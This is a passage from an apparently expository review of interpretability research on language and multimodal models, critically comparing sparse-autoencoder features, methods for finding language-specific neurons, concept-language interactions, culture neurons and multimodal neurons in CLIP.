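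The score also penalizes units whose rescaled activation stays above zero on unrelated images. Suppose ten of 1,000 images show koalas, with a similarity of 0.9 between koala images and 0.01 between all other pairs. A feature that is active only on the koalas scores 0.9. A coordinate that ranges from −4 to 4, with 4 on koalas and 0 on everything else, has a rescaled activation of 1 on koalas and 0.5 on the rest. It scores only 0.01 because nearly all the weight falls on pairs of unrelated images. Both units respond most to the same ten images, so much of the gap in scores may reflect sparsity rather than meaning.

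Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by showing people the 16 images that most activated each of two units and asking which set looked more alike. People agreed with the score in 79 percent of cases overall, and in 56 percent when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1. Asking people to compare the top images of features and feed-forward neurons in the same way would be a better test of the feature view.

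Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, studied the language model of the assistant LLaVA-NeXT rather than the image encoder. They examined the first 5,000 features, which they call neurons, of an SAE on the language model's 24th layer. For each feature, a larger model described what the most activating images had in common and, separately, what the most activating texts had in common. They called a feature multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough, and counted 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal features.

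The last number depends heavily on the threshold. Requiring a similarity of 0.7 instead of 0.8 would give 223 multimodal features, and requiring 0.9 would give only 23. The larger model also saw the accompanying text when describing images, and the accompanying images when describing text, which may have made the two descriptions more alike. Lanza and colleagues didn't count multimodal neurons for comparison. The doughnut neuron that Xu and colleagues found in an earlier LLaVA shows that such neurons exist too.

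### What the SAE leaves out

The reconstruction error of an SAE can be large. In Pach and colleagues' experiments, an SAE that allowed an average of 20 active features per image reproduced 67 percent of the variance in CLIP's vectors. Allowing 50 raised this to 75 percent, and allowing only one reduced it to 31 percent. Under stricter limits, features scored higher for having a single meaning, so the features that are easiest to interpret describe the model least completely.

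People who work with features can reply that the SAE's reconstruction error need not affect their interventions. Deng and colleagues remove a direction from the model's own residual stream, and Andrylie and colleagues add or subtract a vector. Neither replaces the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, so whatever the SAE missed stays in place. This reply works for claims about what a particular feature does, but not for claims about how many language features a model has, because the SAE may have missed some.

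### One concept, several features

SAEs often split what people would call one concept into several features. Andrylie and colleagues found two English features in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, one mainly for conversation and storytelling and the other for formal and factual writing. The model may really make this distinction, in which case separate features are appropriate. But the number of English features then depends on how finely the SAE divides English.

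Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, show that the same can happen between images and text. They trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors from each of four models of the CLIP type, then matched features that tended to be active on the same image–caption pairs. Even well-matched features point in different directions. The image and text features for baseball, for example, have a cosine similarity of only 0.58. (Some of the difference may be noise from training two SAEs separately.)

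A shared SAE can therefore reduce its error by using two features for baseball. With only one, the best compromise would point halfway between the two directions and reproduce (1 + 0.58)/2, or 79 percent, of the squared length of each, leaving 21 percent as error. Lee and colleagues prove for a simplified SAE that, when features are sparse enough, the best solution gives each direction its own feature if the dictionary is large enough. They argue that a smaller dictionary has to merge some directions.

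So the size of the dictionary can determine whether a concept looks multimodal. On the same model, a large SAE may have separate baseball features for images and text, while a small one may have a single feature for both. Lee and colleagues recommend training a separate SAE for each modality and matching the features afterwards, which keeps the reconstruction accurate and still shows which features correspond. Their models produce one vector for an image and one for a caption, so it is unclear how far the result applies to assistants such as LLaVA-NeXT.

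Dictionary size also affects interpretability. In the last layer of CLIP, Pach and colleagues' scores improved overall until the SAE was four times as wide as the original layer. In much wider SAEs, a smaller share of features scored well, although the number that did still grew. One response, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, so the smallest must give a usable reconstruction with a few broad features. It scored higher than the standard design at the same width but explained two or three percentage points less variance.

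The number of language-specific features also depends on the text used to train the SAE. English makes up 74 percent of the documents used to train the Llama SAEs, and German, French, Spanish and Italian make up the rest. These five languages have fewer language-specific features than the other ten. Andrylie and colleagues suggest training SAEs on evenly distributed multilingual text. Until someone does, the counts can't measure how much of the model is used for each language.

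### Features that follow script

Using features instead of neurons doesn't remove the problem of script, since romanizing the text in Verma and colleagues' test replaced most of the selected SAE features too. In Deng and colleagues' experiment with mixed sentences, a Spanish beginning changed the response to a French noun, which script can't explain because both languages use Latin letters. But script may still explain much of what the features for Hindi or Thai respond to.

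Andrylie and colleagues' language identifier classified a German sentence about the Russian chess player Olga Girja as Russian. The sentence included her name in Cyrillic in brackets, and a Russian feature in layer 6 responded to the Cyrillic letters. Another Russian feature, in layer 10, responded to her name in both alphabets, so it followed neither script nor the language of the sentence. The identifier also had 26 Russian features to count and only 13 German ones, and did not correct for the difference.

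## Whether a neuron that prefers a language is needed for it

A neuron prefers Vietnamese if it is much more active on Vietnamese than on other text. The neuron is needed for Vietnamese if removing it makes the model worse at Vietnamese. A neuron can prefer Vietnamese without being needed for it, because other neurons may supply the same information or later layers may not use it. Vietnamese may also depend on neurons that are equally active in every language. LAPE selects neurons by preference, and researchers test whether the neurons are needed only afterwards, for a whole set at once. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) argue that language-specific neurons should be defined by need, and they report that neurons selected by LAPE almost entirely fail that test.

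### Selective units in earlier networks

The same doubt came up earlier about image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each neuron (or each feature map, in convolutional networks) by

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activity on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 5 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.67. They then ablated the neurons or feature maps one at a time. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage, with a correlation of 0.095. In a network for small photographs the correlation was −0.43, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less.

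They measured the damage over all classes together, which can hide a large effect on one class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes a later test by Zhou and colleagues, who measured the largest drop in accuracy for any single class. Some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, while many others were unimportant.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, made a similar comparison for grammar in multilingual BERT and XLM-R. As in the study by Stańczak and colleagues, the "neurons" are the numbers in a word's vector. They ranked these numbers in three ways, two based on classifiers and one on how much a number's average differs between, say, singular and plural words. The ranking by averages was not the best guide to what a classifier could read, but changing its top-ranked numbers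 affected the model's predictions more than changing those from the other two rankings. The information a classifier can find overlapped only partly with the information the model uses. Selecting by activity isn't always a mistake, since here it better identified the numbers the model uses.

### How CRANE selects neurons

CRANE first estimates each neuron's relevance, which is how much it contributed to an output. It does this with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back from the output through the network one layer at a time. Each layer divides the score among its inputs and keeps the total constant. In the simplest version, the shares are proportional to the inputs' contributions, so two neurons that contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4 receive three quarters and one quarter of its score. Le and Li use an extension that also handles attention, and they combine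 the results over tokens to get one relevance value per neuron for each text.

They don't select the neurons with the highest relevance. For each language they take a neuron's relevance values R over many texts and compute the kurtosis,

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest. After normalizing it within each layer, they look for neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others.

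High kurtosis is an odd criterion for finding the neurons a language needs. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 on one Vietnamese text in a hundred and 0 on the rest. Its kurtosis is 98. A second neuron, whose relevance alternates between 9 and 11, contributes a thousand times as much in total but has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. CRANE would rank the first neuron above the second. Le and Li use kurtosis only to find candidates, so their case that these neurons are needed depends on what happens when they remove them.

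To test a set, they zero the outputs of its neurons and measure the fall in each language's score. (They define a neuron as a column of an MLP weight matrix, which may not always correspond to one element of the hidden vector.) They summarize the result as LangSpec-F1, which combines two quantities:

precision = drop in target language / (drop in target language + largest drop in another language)

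recall = drop in target language / original score in target language

LangSpec-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If accuracy improves, the drop is counted as zero. For example, removing the Vietnamese set lowers Vietnamese accuracy from 37.2 to 22.3 percent, a drop of 14.9 points. The largest drop in any other language is 10.6 points, in English. Precision is therefore 14.9 / (14.9 + 10.6), or 0.58, recall is 14.9 / 37.2, or 0.40, and the score is 0.47.

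### Results for English, Chinese and Vietnamese

Le and Li tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a different multiple-choice benchmark in each language. Its original accuracy was 45.8 percent on MMLU (English), 34.7 percent on C-Eval (Chinese) and 37.2 percent on Belebele (Vietnamese). The table shows the drops in accuracy in percentage points, with negative values for improvements.

| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
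|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE, English set | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese set | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.08 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese set | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 0.47 |
| LAPE, English set | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| LAPE, Chinese set | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.03 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese set | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.00 |
| Random, English budget | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Random, Chinese budget | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
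| Random, Vietnamese budget | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

Disabling the LAPE sets has almost no effect on these benchmarks, and disabling random neurons does more harm. CRANE clearly finds neurons that the model needs, at least for English and Vietnamese. It fails for Chinese, where disabling its set harms Vietnamese more than Chinese and the set scores lower than random neurons.

It is less clear that CRANE's neurons are specific to a language. All three benchmarks offer four options, so guessing gives 25 percent, and the original model is only 20.8, 9.7 and 12.2 points above chance. Removing the English set reduces this margin by 53 percent in English, 69 percent in Chinese and 75 percent in Vietnamese, so by this measure the English set matters least for English. Removing the Vietnamese set eliminates the whole Vietnamese margin, but also half of the English margin and two thirds of the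 Chinese one. LangSpec-F1 does not show this because it divides by the full score, including the part expected from guessing.

The pattern also changes with the task. When GPT-4o graded answers to open questions from 1 to 10, removing the Vietnamese set lowered English grades by 1.1 points and Vietnamese grades by only 0.2. Removing the Chinese set lowered Chinese grades most, which it had not done on multiple choice. Grades before removal were only between 1.9 and 3.2, so they had little room to fall. Le and Li then removed the same sets from the chat version of the model, whose grades had been between 6.8 and 8.0. Removing the English set lowered Vietnamese grades by 3.8 points and English grades by 2.0. Removing the Vietnamese set had the intended effect, lowering Vietnamese grades by 2.1 points and English grades by less than 0.1.

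Le and Li describe the neurons as selective but not exclusive. That fits the Vietnamese set reasonably well, but the English set looks more like a collection of shared neurons.

### Why LAPE neurons matter for perplexity and not for these benchmarks

Tang and colleagues found a clear diagonal pattern in their perplexity matrix for LAPE, using the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as Le and Li. A difference between models therefore can't explain why the LAPE sets fail in Le and Li's test.

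Perplexity depends on the probability of every correct token, whereas a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model rates highest. Suppose a model gives four options log-probabilities of −2.0, −3.0, −3.5 and −4.0, and removing some neurons lowers each by 0.9. The probability of every option falls by more than half, but the first is still the most probable, so accuracy doesn't change. A neuron in the last layers that helps to produce Vietnamese words could therefore greatly affect perplexity but barely affect which answer the model chooses.

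*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* measures both NLL and accuracy after intervening on LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, so the two measures can be compared directly. Replacing the activations of a language's LAPE neurons with their average over the other languages raised that language's NLL by 0.57 nats on average, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.8. It also lowered the language's Belebele accuracy by an average of 2.75 points, from 47.0 percent. The loss was 6.2 points in Japanese, 4.6 in Vietnamese and 3.3 in Chinese, but below 1 in French and English. Accuracy is therefore the less sensitive measure, but it does show an effect, so Le and Li's scores near zero don't hold for LAPE neurons in general. Belebele has 900 questions per language, so an accuracy of 37 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the changes in Le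 and Li's LAPE rows are all smaller than that.

Model size may affect whether removing these neurons makes generated text worse. When Tang and colleagues removed the LAPE neurons for Chinese from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, GPT-4's grades for its Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46. In Le and Li's test of the smaller base model, the corresponding grade rose from 2.37 to 2.67, but these scores are so close to the minimum of 1 that they are weak evidence either way.

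Studies also differ in how many neurons they select. Tang and colleagues select 1 percent of a model's neurons for all languages together, while *Language Arithmetics* varies the share from 1 to 5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues remove 2 percent for each language, which is 9,175 neurons in Mistral. Le and Li state that they used the same number of neurons for every method but don't report that number.

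Armstrong and colleagues cite Le and Li's result as proof that preference doesn't imply need, yet removing their own sets of neurons, also selected by activity, does great damage. Removing even 0.5 percent of Mistral's neurons (2,293) raises NLL on Chinese by 6.09 nats, although removing the same percentage in Qwen2.5 raises it by only 0.57. They contrast their results with LAPE's smaller changes in perplexity, but the figures aren't comparable because they remove many more neurons and report nats. Their results show that a search based on activity can find sets of neurons a language needs, but a low LAPE score is still weak evidence that any particular neuron is needed.

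### Comparing whole distributions of activations

LAPE may pick many unimportant neurons because it only counts how often the gate factor is above zero. Suppose a neuron's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on English text and between 0.8 and 1.8 on French text. They are practically always positive in both languages, so both activation probabilities are 1 and the LAPE is ln 2, the maximum for two languages. But any activation below 0.8 must come from English text and any above 1 from French.

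The distribution-aware method measures this with the overlap coefficient. If p and q are the probability densities of a neuron's activations in two languages, it is

overlap = ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv

The overlap ranges from 0 for fully separate distributions to 1 for identical ones. In the example, each density equals 1 wherever it isn't zero, and the only range where both are non-zero is 0.8 to 1, so the overlap is 0.2.

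The method computes the overlap for every pair of languages, then tries every way of dividing the languages into two groups and keeps the division whose largest overlap between groups is smallest. Suppose a neuron's distributions for Chinese and Japanese overlap by 0.7, those for the other languages overlap with each other by 0.8, and the largest overlap between Chinese or Japanese and any other language is 0.3. Putting Chinese alone would leave an overlap of 0.7 between the groups, so the best division puts Chinese and Japanese together, with a value of 0.3.

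The neuron passes if that value is below a threshold (0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B), and it then belongs to the smaller group of languages. It is a single-language neuron if that group contains one language and a multi-language neuron if it contains more. For the seven languages Tang and colleagues used, the method selects 2,972 single-language and 654 multi-language neurons, together about 0.8 percent of the network's neurons.

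This is still selection by preference, because the overlap doesn't depend on the output. The overlap also ignores distance. Activations of −0.01 in one language and −0.02 in another would count as fully separate if they varied very little, even though such a small difference could hardly affect anything. Two measures that take distance into account, used to select the same number of neurons, gave sets that did only about half to two thirds as much damage.

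### Damage per neuron

To test the sets, the researchers replace each neuron's activation with its average over the non-target languages. They then compute a selectivity score from the damage matrix. For each set, they average the rise in NLL over the set's own languages and, separately, over all the others. The score is the sum of the own-language averages divided by the sum of the other-language averages. For the invented matrix of Chinese, Japanese and Hindi in the first section, the score is 2.40/0.475, or 5.1.

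Ablating the single-language sets in Llama 3.1 raises NLL on Wikipedia text by 1.20 nats in their own language and 0.006 in the others, a selectivity of about 200. As with the ratios of Armstrong and colleagues, the exact score is unimportant because the denominator is so small. The damage per neuron, averaged over languages, is 4.9 times LAPE's on Wikipedia and 5.4 times on FLORES+.

The control is better than in most studies in this area. Moving the activations of random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations raised NLL by only 0.013 nats, equally in all languages, so a large shift in activation is not enough to cause the damage.

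They also compared the two selections directly. Of LAPE's 4,587 neurons, 78 percent are not in the single-language sets, and ablating these does the least damage, 0.10 nats on average. Ablating the 989 neurons that both methods select does 0.27 nats of damage, even though there are far fewer of them. This supports Le and Li's suspicion that many neurons with a low LAPE matter little. Verma and colleagues found something similar when they compared the neurons LAPE selects for normal and shuffled text. Zeroing those selected only for normal text had weak effects and even lowered perplexity in English and French.

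LAPE also depends on where researchers measure activity. In Llama 3.1, the gate factor is positive about 25 percent of the time, but the neuron's full activation is positive half the time in every language, so counting its positive values does little to distinguish languages. When the researchers selected neurons by full activation but still intervened on the gate factor, average selectivity fell from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE and from 274 to 194 for their own method.

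### Neurons that must stay quiet on English

The methods differ most in English. LAPE finds 61 English neurons in Llama 3.1, and replacing their activations raises English NLL by 0.004 nats. The distribution-aware method finds 188, and replacing their activations raises it by 1.47 nats. This also lowers scores by 6.6 points on the English part of Belebele and by 12 points on grade-school maths problems in English, while replacing the activations of the LAPE neurons lowers each score by less than half a point.

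Setting the same 188 neurons to zero, however, raises English NLL by only 0.011. Their gate factor averages 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages, and 70 percent of them have a negative average on English. Zeroing therefore leaves them close to their normal state on English. The researchers conclude that these neurons encode English through negative activations, which LAPE ignores.

It seems at least as accurate to describe these neurons as shared by the other six languages. Most of them are active on those languages and quiet on English, and the method assigns them to English only because one language is a smaller group than six. Raising their activation to 0.69 on an English text probably causes the model to misidentify the language. To process English, the model needs these neurons to stay quiet but hardly needs their contribution.

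The figure of 4.9 also depends on the choice of intervention. The same calculation on the published results for zeroing gives 2.4 times LAPE's damage per neuron. The total damage over the seven languages is slightly higher for LAPE, which removes more neurons.

Neurons that prefer a language may contribute unevenly, as in the case of Spanish. Zeroing the 616 Spanish neurons raises NLL by 0.17 nats, while replacing each neuron's activation with its average over other languages raises it by 1.84 nats. These replacement values average −0.01 across the set, so for most of the neurons the two interventions must be nearly the same. The extra damage probably comes from a small number of neurons that are strongly active in other languages.

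### Chinese neurons that also serve Japanese

Chinese is the exception among the seven languages. Llama 3.1 has only 27 single-language neurons for it, and replacing their activations raises Chinese NLL by 0.009 nats. Another 376 neurons are associated with both Chinese and at least one other language, so 93.3 percent of the neurons associated with Chinese are multi-language.

| Language | Single-language neurons | Multi-language neurons | Share that are multi-language |
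|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 27 | 376 | 93.3% |
| Japanese | 247 | 371 | 60.0% |
| Vietnamese | 199 | 148 | 42.7% |
| English | 188 | 76 | 28.8% |
| Spanish | 616 | 220 | 26.3% |
| French | 780 | 198 | 20.2% |
| Indonesian | 915 | 84 | 8.4% |

The largest group has 232 neurons and covers only Chinese and Japanese. The researchers attribute this pairing to the characters the two languages share. Replacing the group's activations raises NLL by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese, so both languages depend on the group, though not necessarily on every neuron in it.

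These results make it hard to describe a whole model's language neurons as either "specific" or "shared". Within the small part of the network that distinguishes languages, French relies mainly on its own neurons, while Chinese relies on neurons it shares with Japanese. A language can also depend on neurons that don't distinguish languages. Both of these methods exclude such neurons, but CRANE's English set may contain them.

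As with LAPE, the labels depend on the choice of languages. If the seven languages included Malay, which is very similar to Indonesian, many of the 915 single-language neurons for Indonesian would probably count as multi-language neurons.

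## Whether one neuron can carry both a concept and a language

Most tests for language neurons average over the topics of the texts. If a neuron responds most strongly to Chinese, these tests don't show whether it also responds to a concept such as heat, or responds only to heat in Chinese. Researchers have to vary the concept and the language separately to find out.

### Two concepts in two languages

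The smallest such test uses two concepts in two languages. Suppose two neurons have these activations:

| Prompt | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| "Big" in English | 0 | 0 |
| "Hot" in English | 1 | 0 |
| "Big" in Chinese | 1 | 0 |
| "Hot" in Chinese | 2 | 2 |

The interaction measures how far the last activation differs from what the concept and the language would contribute separately:

interaction = a(hot, Chinese) − a(hot, English) − a(big, Chinese) + a(big, English)

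For neuron A, the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because heat adds 1 in either language and Chinese adds 1 for either concept. For neuron B, it is 2, because the neuron is active only for one concept in one language. Both neurons carry information about concept and language, but only B encodes the combination.

Comparing averages does not reveal this difference. Neuron A averages 0.5 on English and 1.5 on Chinese, while neuron B averages 0 and 1, so both average 1 higher on Chinese. Both also average 1 higher on "hot" than on "big".

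The concept is also rare in ordinary text. If one token in a thousand is about heat, A is active on every Chinese token and 0.1 percent of English ones. Its LAPE is about 0.008, close to that of an ideal Chinese neuron, so Tang and colleagues' search would find it. B is active on only 0.1 percent of Chinese tokens, too few to meet their requirement for frequent activity, so the search would miss it.

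Gated neurons could easily behave like B, because they multiply two factors. If g · x is 2 in Chinese and 0 in English, and u · x is 1 for heat and 0 otherwise, the activation is 1.76 for heat in Chinese and 0 in the other three cases.

Even a large interaction does not prove joint encoding, because a neuron that detects only the Chinese character for "hot" would give the same four numbers as B. Ruling this out requires testing several Chinese expressions for heat that share no tokens.

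### Why addition may be enough

A model that answers in Chinese has to choose a word with the right meaning in the right language. It can do this without neurons like B if some neurons contribute the meaning and others the language. Suppose some neurons add 5 to the logit of every word for "hot", in any language, and others add 5 to the logit of every Chinese word. (Logits are the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities.) The Chinese word for "hot" then has a logit of 10, the English word "hot" and the Chinese word for "big" have 5 each, and the English word "big" has 0. Probabilities are proportional to e raised to the logit, so among these four words the Chinese word for "hot" has a probability of 98.7 percent.

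### German word fragments

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest case of a combination. It studies a neuron that is active on German text in the smallest Pythia model, much like the French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues described. Setting the German neuron to its average value on English raised the loss on German text by more than 10 percent.

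They then separated the neuron's direct and indirect effects on the output. To measure the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but gave all later layers the activations from a normal run, so that only the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream could change the prediction. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact and gave the later layers the activations from a run in which it was ablated.

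The neuron's direct and indirect effects were both large. Its direct effect is to raise the logits of common German tokens while hardly affecting common English ones, a separate contribution like neuron A's. Its indirect effect comes through later parts of the network that detect a sequence of German tokens and predict the next one. These parts work only when the German neuron is active, so they combine a language with a word fragment. Quirke and colleagues call them contextual n-grams, where an n-gram is a sequence of n tokens.

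They tested 189 three-token sequences, each placed after 20 random tokens drawn from the 100 most common in German. This showed that the prediction depended on the sequence and on German context, but didn't require the context to be a meaningful sentence. Ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on these sequences. However, they had selected sequences on which the neuron had a large indirect effect, so the result doesn't show how common the mechanism is.

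It is also uncertain whether single neurons combine the language with the tokens. The abstract describes neurons in late layers that activate only if the German neuron does, but according to a later passage, the contextual n-grams don't line up with individual neurons. These n-grams are also sequences of word fragments, not concepts. The experiment is good evidence that a network can make its use of tokens depend on the language, but much weaker evidence for neurons that stand for one concept in one language.

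The model didn't seem to need the combination at first. Early in training, it learned to predict nearly all the German sequences, and ablating the German neuron barely affected those predictions. The predictions came to depend on the neuron only gradually, while the loss on those sequences hardly improved. Quirke and colleagues suspect that this dependence reduces interference from superposition, because requiring German context would keep unrelated English text from partly activating the detectors for German sequences.

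### Facts in English and Chinese

Researchers can test the same fact in different languages. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, gave two multilingual models, m-BERT and m-GPT, incomplete sentences such as "The capital of Tanzania is" in English and Chinese. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the correct answer. This method raises a neuron's activation in small steps from a baseline to its actual value and adds up the effects on the probability.

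For each language, they kept the neurons whose contribution exceeded a set fraction of the largest contribution. They found the neurons kept for both languages, which they call "language-independent knowledge neurons", mainly in the last one or two layers of both models.

This selection excludes neurons like B, which contribute nothing in English, but not neurons like A, which contribute in both languages, though more in Chinese. The name "language-independent" is therefore too strong, since a neuron can contribute to a fact in both languages and still carry information about which language is being used.

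Chen and colleagues next suppressed or amplified the neurons. For each change, they divided the average effect on the relevant fact's probability by the average effect on an unrelated fact's, then added the two ratios. Neurons that affect both facts equally would score 2.

| Neurons changed | m-BERT, English | m-GPT, English | m-BERT, Chinese | m-GPT, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found in both languages | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
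| Those found in the other language | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Those of each language in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

The scores for Chinese support the claim that these neurons carry facts across languages. The scores for English support it only weakly, because they are close to 2, which means the changes affected unrelated facts almost as much. Chen and colleagues also argue that changing the neurons of each language in turn works less well, which is true for Chinese, but for English it works considerably better.

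They also found pairs of neurons in which suppressing either one alone has little effect on a fact's probability, but suppressing both greatly lowers it. They found similar pairs in BERT and GPT-2, which they used as monolingual comparisons, so this duplication doesn't require a second language. Because of the duplication, removing neurons one at a time can miss some that carry a fact.

### Culture neurons

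Culture is harder to vary independently of language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two in four models, using English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They selected language neurons by running LAPE on Wikipedia, then computed the same entropy over cultures instead of languages, using 10 million tokens per culture from a collection of proverbs, survey answers, social norms, literature and similar material. They removed each culture's language neurons from its culture neurons and called the rest "pure" culture neurons.

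On average, 56.7 percent of the culture neurons were pure in this sense, and the rest were also specific to the associated language. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing only the pure neurons raised perplexity on the cultural texts about 76 percent as much as zeroing all the culture neurons. Perplexity on the texts of other cultures hardly changed, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

These results don't yet show that the pure neurons encode culture. In one example, Namazifard and Galke turn a survey question into the German sentence for "Family is important in my life", which has little in it that is specific to German culture. In a two-by-two test of culture and language, this sentence covers only German culture in German. Distinguishing a neuron for the culture from a neuron for the language also requires texts about German culture in Chinese and about Chinese culture in German.

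The subtraction can't make up for the missing texts, because the language neurons were selected on Wikipedia and the culture neurons on very different material. A German neuron that is active mainly in informal writing could fall below the cut-off on Wikipedia and be counted as purely cultural. Even shuffling the words in each sentence replaced roughly a quarter of the units that Verma and colleagues selected. Part of the 56.7 percent may therefore result from selecting the two sets of neurons on different text.

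Namazifard and Galke also report that no pure culture neuron belongs to all six cultures, and conclude that models represent culture in a highly specific way. But a neuron equally active in all six has the highest possible entropy, so their method would exclude it from the start.

### Neurons as parts of a circuit

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* comes closest to varying concept and language independently. Its main claim is that researchers can find small circuits without SAE features. A circuit here is a set of units that can perform a task even when researchers replace all other units' activations with averages.

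The main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher logit than "has". If the difference is 4 in the full model and 0 when every unit has its average value, a circuit that restores a difference of 3.6 has a faithfulness of 0.9. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, roughly the same number as when the circuit was built from SAE features of the feed-forward output.

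Earlier comparisons favoured features partly because they used the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output instead of those of its hidden vector. Circuits built from output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger. This weakens one argument for the feature view, although a small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons.

### Fifty-four questions about opposites

In the same paper, researchers asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages, with one prompt per word in each language, 54 in total. For each prompt, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the logits of the five most likely next tokens.

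They then used AUROC to score how well these contributions identify a language. For Chinese, this is the probability that a neuron's contribution is higher on a random Chinese prompt than on a random prompt in another language, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every Chinese prompt ranks above all the others, 0 means every Chinese prompt ranks below them, and 0.5 is chance. They scored neurons the same way for each word and each attribute (size, speed and temperature), and examined those with scores of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

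Hundreds of neurons strongly distinguished a language, and tens distinguished a word or an attribute. Language neurons were most common in the final layers, while word neurons occurred in early and middle layers and attribute neurons only in middle layers. For example, a layer-2 neuron for "cold" responded to both German "kalter" and Spanish "fría". The researchers found no neuron that controls the output language by itself. Among the listed language neurons, a Hindi neuron in the last layer made the largest average contribution, 24 percent of the total, and most others contributed less than 5 percent.

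The scoring can find neurons like A, which add a concept and a language, but would miss neurons like B, which respond only to the combination. Suppose a neuron contributes only when the question is about "hot" in Chinese. One of the six Chinese prompts then ranks above all 48 prompts in other languages and the remaining five tie with them, so the neuron's score for Chinese is (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6, or 0.58. Its score for "hot" is 0.56. A neuron like A, which contributes 1 for Chinese, 1 for "hot" and 2 for both, scores 0.93 for Chinese and 0.95 for "hot".

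One neuron in layer 22 appears in the lists for Chinese, for size and for "small". Its contributions are negative, averaging −0.98 percent of the total on Chinese prompts and −0.24 percent on the others. They average −0.71 percent on prompts about size and −0.29 percent on the rest. The neuron may respond to Chinese and to size separately, or mainly to questions about size in Chinese, and these averages don't show which.

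Automatic descriptions of what activates a neuron can't settle such questions either. The description of one neuron in layer 25 mentions "más" and "più", the Spanish and Italian words for "more", which suggests that the neuron is for one kind of word in two languages. But the neuron has a perfect score of 1 for "slow", which means it contributes more to the answer about "slow" in each of the nine languages than to any other answer.

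The prompts would allow a direct test. Each neuron has a value for every combination of word and language, so researchers could compute the interaction for any two words in any two languages. But with only one prompt per combination, they couldn't tell a real interaction from the effect of particular wording. The prompts in each language presumably also use the same question with a different word inserted, so a neuron that responds to the Hindi word for "opposite" would look like a neuron for Hindi. Asking each question in several ways that share few tokens would address both problems.

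## Neurons that respond to both text and images

A neuron that responds to both images and text may respond to the same concept in each, as the doughnut neuron in LLaVA appears to, or to unrelated concepts, for example doughnuts in images and an unrelated word in text. Studies of "multimodal neurons" don't always test for this difference, and they use "text" in different senses. Some show the model pictures of words, while others record activations on text tokens or check only which words a neuron makes more likely in the output.

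### Photographs, drawings and written names

In 2005, neuroscientists reported neurons in the human brain that responded to one person, such as the actress Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and images of her name. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described similar neurons in CLIP. They studied only the image encoder, which is a convolutional network in the versions of CLIP they used. They use "neuron" to mean one channel of the encoder's last convolutional layer, not an element of a feed-forward block. The encoder never receives text tokens, so its neurons respond to text only when it appears as letters in an image, which the network has learned to read from the pixels.

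For each neuron, the researchers looked at the images that activated it most and at the English words that activated it most when drawn as images. They also used feature visualization, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. One neuron responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". Another responded to crosses, paintings of Jesus and his written name.

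These neurons respond to more than their labels name. The Spider-Man neuron also responds to real spiders, and a neuron for Donald Trump also responds, though more weakly, to people who worked with him, such as Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues compare them to topics, which cover things that tend to occur together. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76 percent interpretable, 18 percent polysemantic and 6 percent uninterpretable. Because the sample is small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64 to 88 percent.

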